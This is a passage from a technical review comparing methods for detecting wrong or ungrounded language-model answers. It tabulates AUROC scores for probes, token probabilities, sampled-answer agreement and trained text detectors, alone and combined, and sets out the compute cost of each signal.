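The table compares each combination with its best part. Scores are AUROC unless the table gives a percentage or a rank correlation. Most of the published intervals are for the gain over output or text signals alone, so they don't show that the combination beats its best part.

| Study | Signals combined | Best single score | Combined score | Published interval |
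|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-J, BoolQ | Probe and query | 62.5% | 62.7% | None |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-J, CREAK | Probe and query | 71.0% | 71.3% | None |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT2-XL, SciQ | Probe and query | 78.8% | 79.7% | None |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-J, SciQ | Probe and query | 88.6% | 90.5% | None |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen, recall | Hidden states and five output groups | 0.9889 (outputs) | 0.9905 | Gain over outputs: 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
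| Li and colleagues, Llama, recall | Same | 0.9712 (outputs) | 0.9752 | Gain over outputs: 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen, multiple choice | Same | 0.8292 (hidden states) | 0.8487 | Gain over outputs: 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama, multiple choice | Same, with the full reply | 0.7916 (hidden states) | 0.8075 | Gain over outputs: 0.0264 to 0.0515 |
| *Grounding Probes* | Probe and trained text detector | 0.894 (probe) | 0.924 | Combined score: 0.913 to 0.935 |
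| Subhnil and colleagues, 4B model | Probe and text features | 0.814 (probe) | 0.815 | Gain over text: 0.034 to 0.040 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B model | Probe and text features | 0.809 (probe) | 0.813 | Gain over text: 0.037 to 0.045 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Hidden states and nine other measurements | 0.766 (correctness probe) | 0.772 | Gain over the nine: −0.001 to 0.137 |
| Miyazato and colleagues, best of six cases | Hidden states and attention outputs | 0.871 (attention) | 0.874 | None |
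| Miyazato and colleagues, worst of six cases | Hidden states and attention outputs | 0.826 (hidden states) | 0.802 | None |
| Schwartz, validation | Classifier and prompted model | 0.467 (rank correlation) | 0.470 | None |
| Schwartz, test | Classifier and prompted model | 0.454 (rank correlation) | 0.485 | None |

### What each signal costs

A small gain can be worthwhile if it takes little extra computation. A model already computes its hidden states and token probabilities when it writes an answer, and a linear probe adds only one dot product, which took less than half a millisecond in *Grounding Probes*. Most of the work comes earlier, in collecting labelled answers and training the probe, which works only for the model it was trained on.

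P(True) requires the model to process a second prompt, but not to write a reply. Stated confidence requires a few more tokens, or many more if the model reasons before giving a number. Repeated sampling uses the most compute of the common signals. According to *Grounding Probes*, comparing the meanings of several sampled answers takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and can take seconds per question.

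In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the output signals included the agreement among six answers to each question, while the probe read one token of one answer and scored slightly higher. Someone who can read hidden states might therefore start with the probe and the token probabilities, and add repeated sampling only if it improves the result enough to justify the extra computation. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of the outputs' performance came from sampling, or how much computation each signal required.

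Reading a separate observer model takes more computation than reading the model that wrote the answer, because the observer has to process the whole text, but it also works for models whose hidden states are not public. On an A100, a graphics processor for data centres, processing the text took from 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 198 with a 14-billion-parameter one. LettuceDetect took 81 milliseconds. Running the larger observer and LettuceDetect in sequence would take about 280 milliseconds. Running them in parallel on two processors should take 198, but a test was a third slower than expected. Using the smallest observer reduced accuracy only slightly, since its ensemble with LettuceDetect still reached an AUROC of 0.915.

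| Signal | Additional work for each answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One pass over a new prompt | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A short reply, or a long one with reasoning | Text only |
| Agreement in meaning among repeated answers | Five to ten times the cost of one answer | Text only |
| Probe of the answering model | One dot product, under 0.5 ms | Its hidden states and labelled answers |
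| Probe of a separate observer | One pass over the text, 60–198 ms | The observer's hidden states and labelled answers |
| Trained text detector | One pass over the text, 53–81 ms | Text and, for training, labelled passages |
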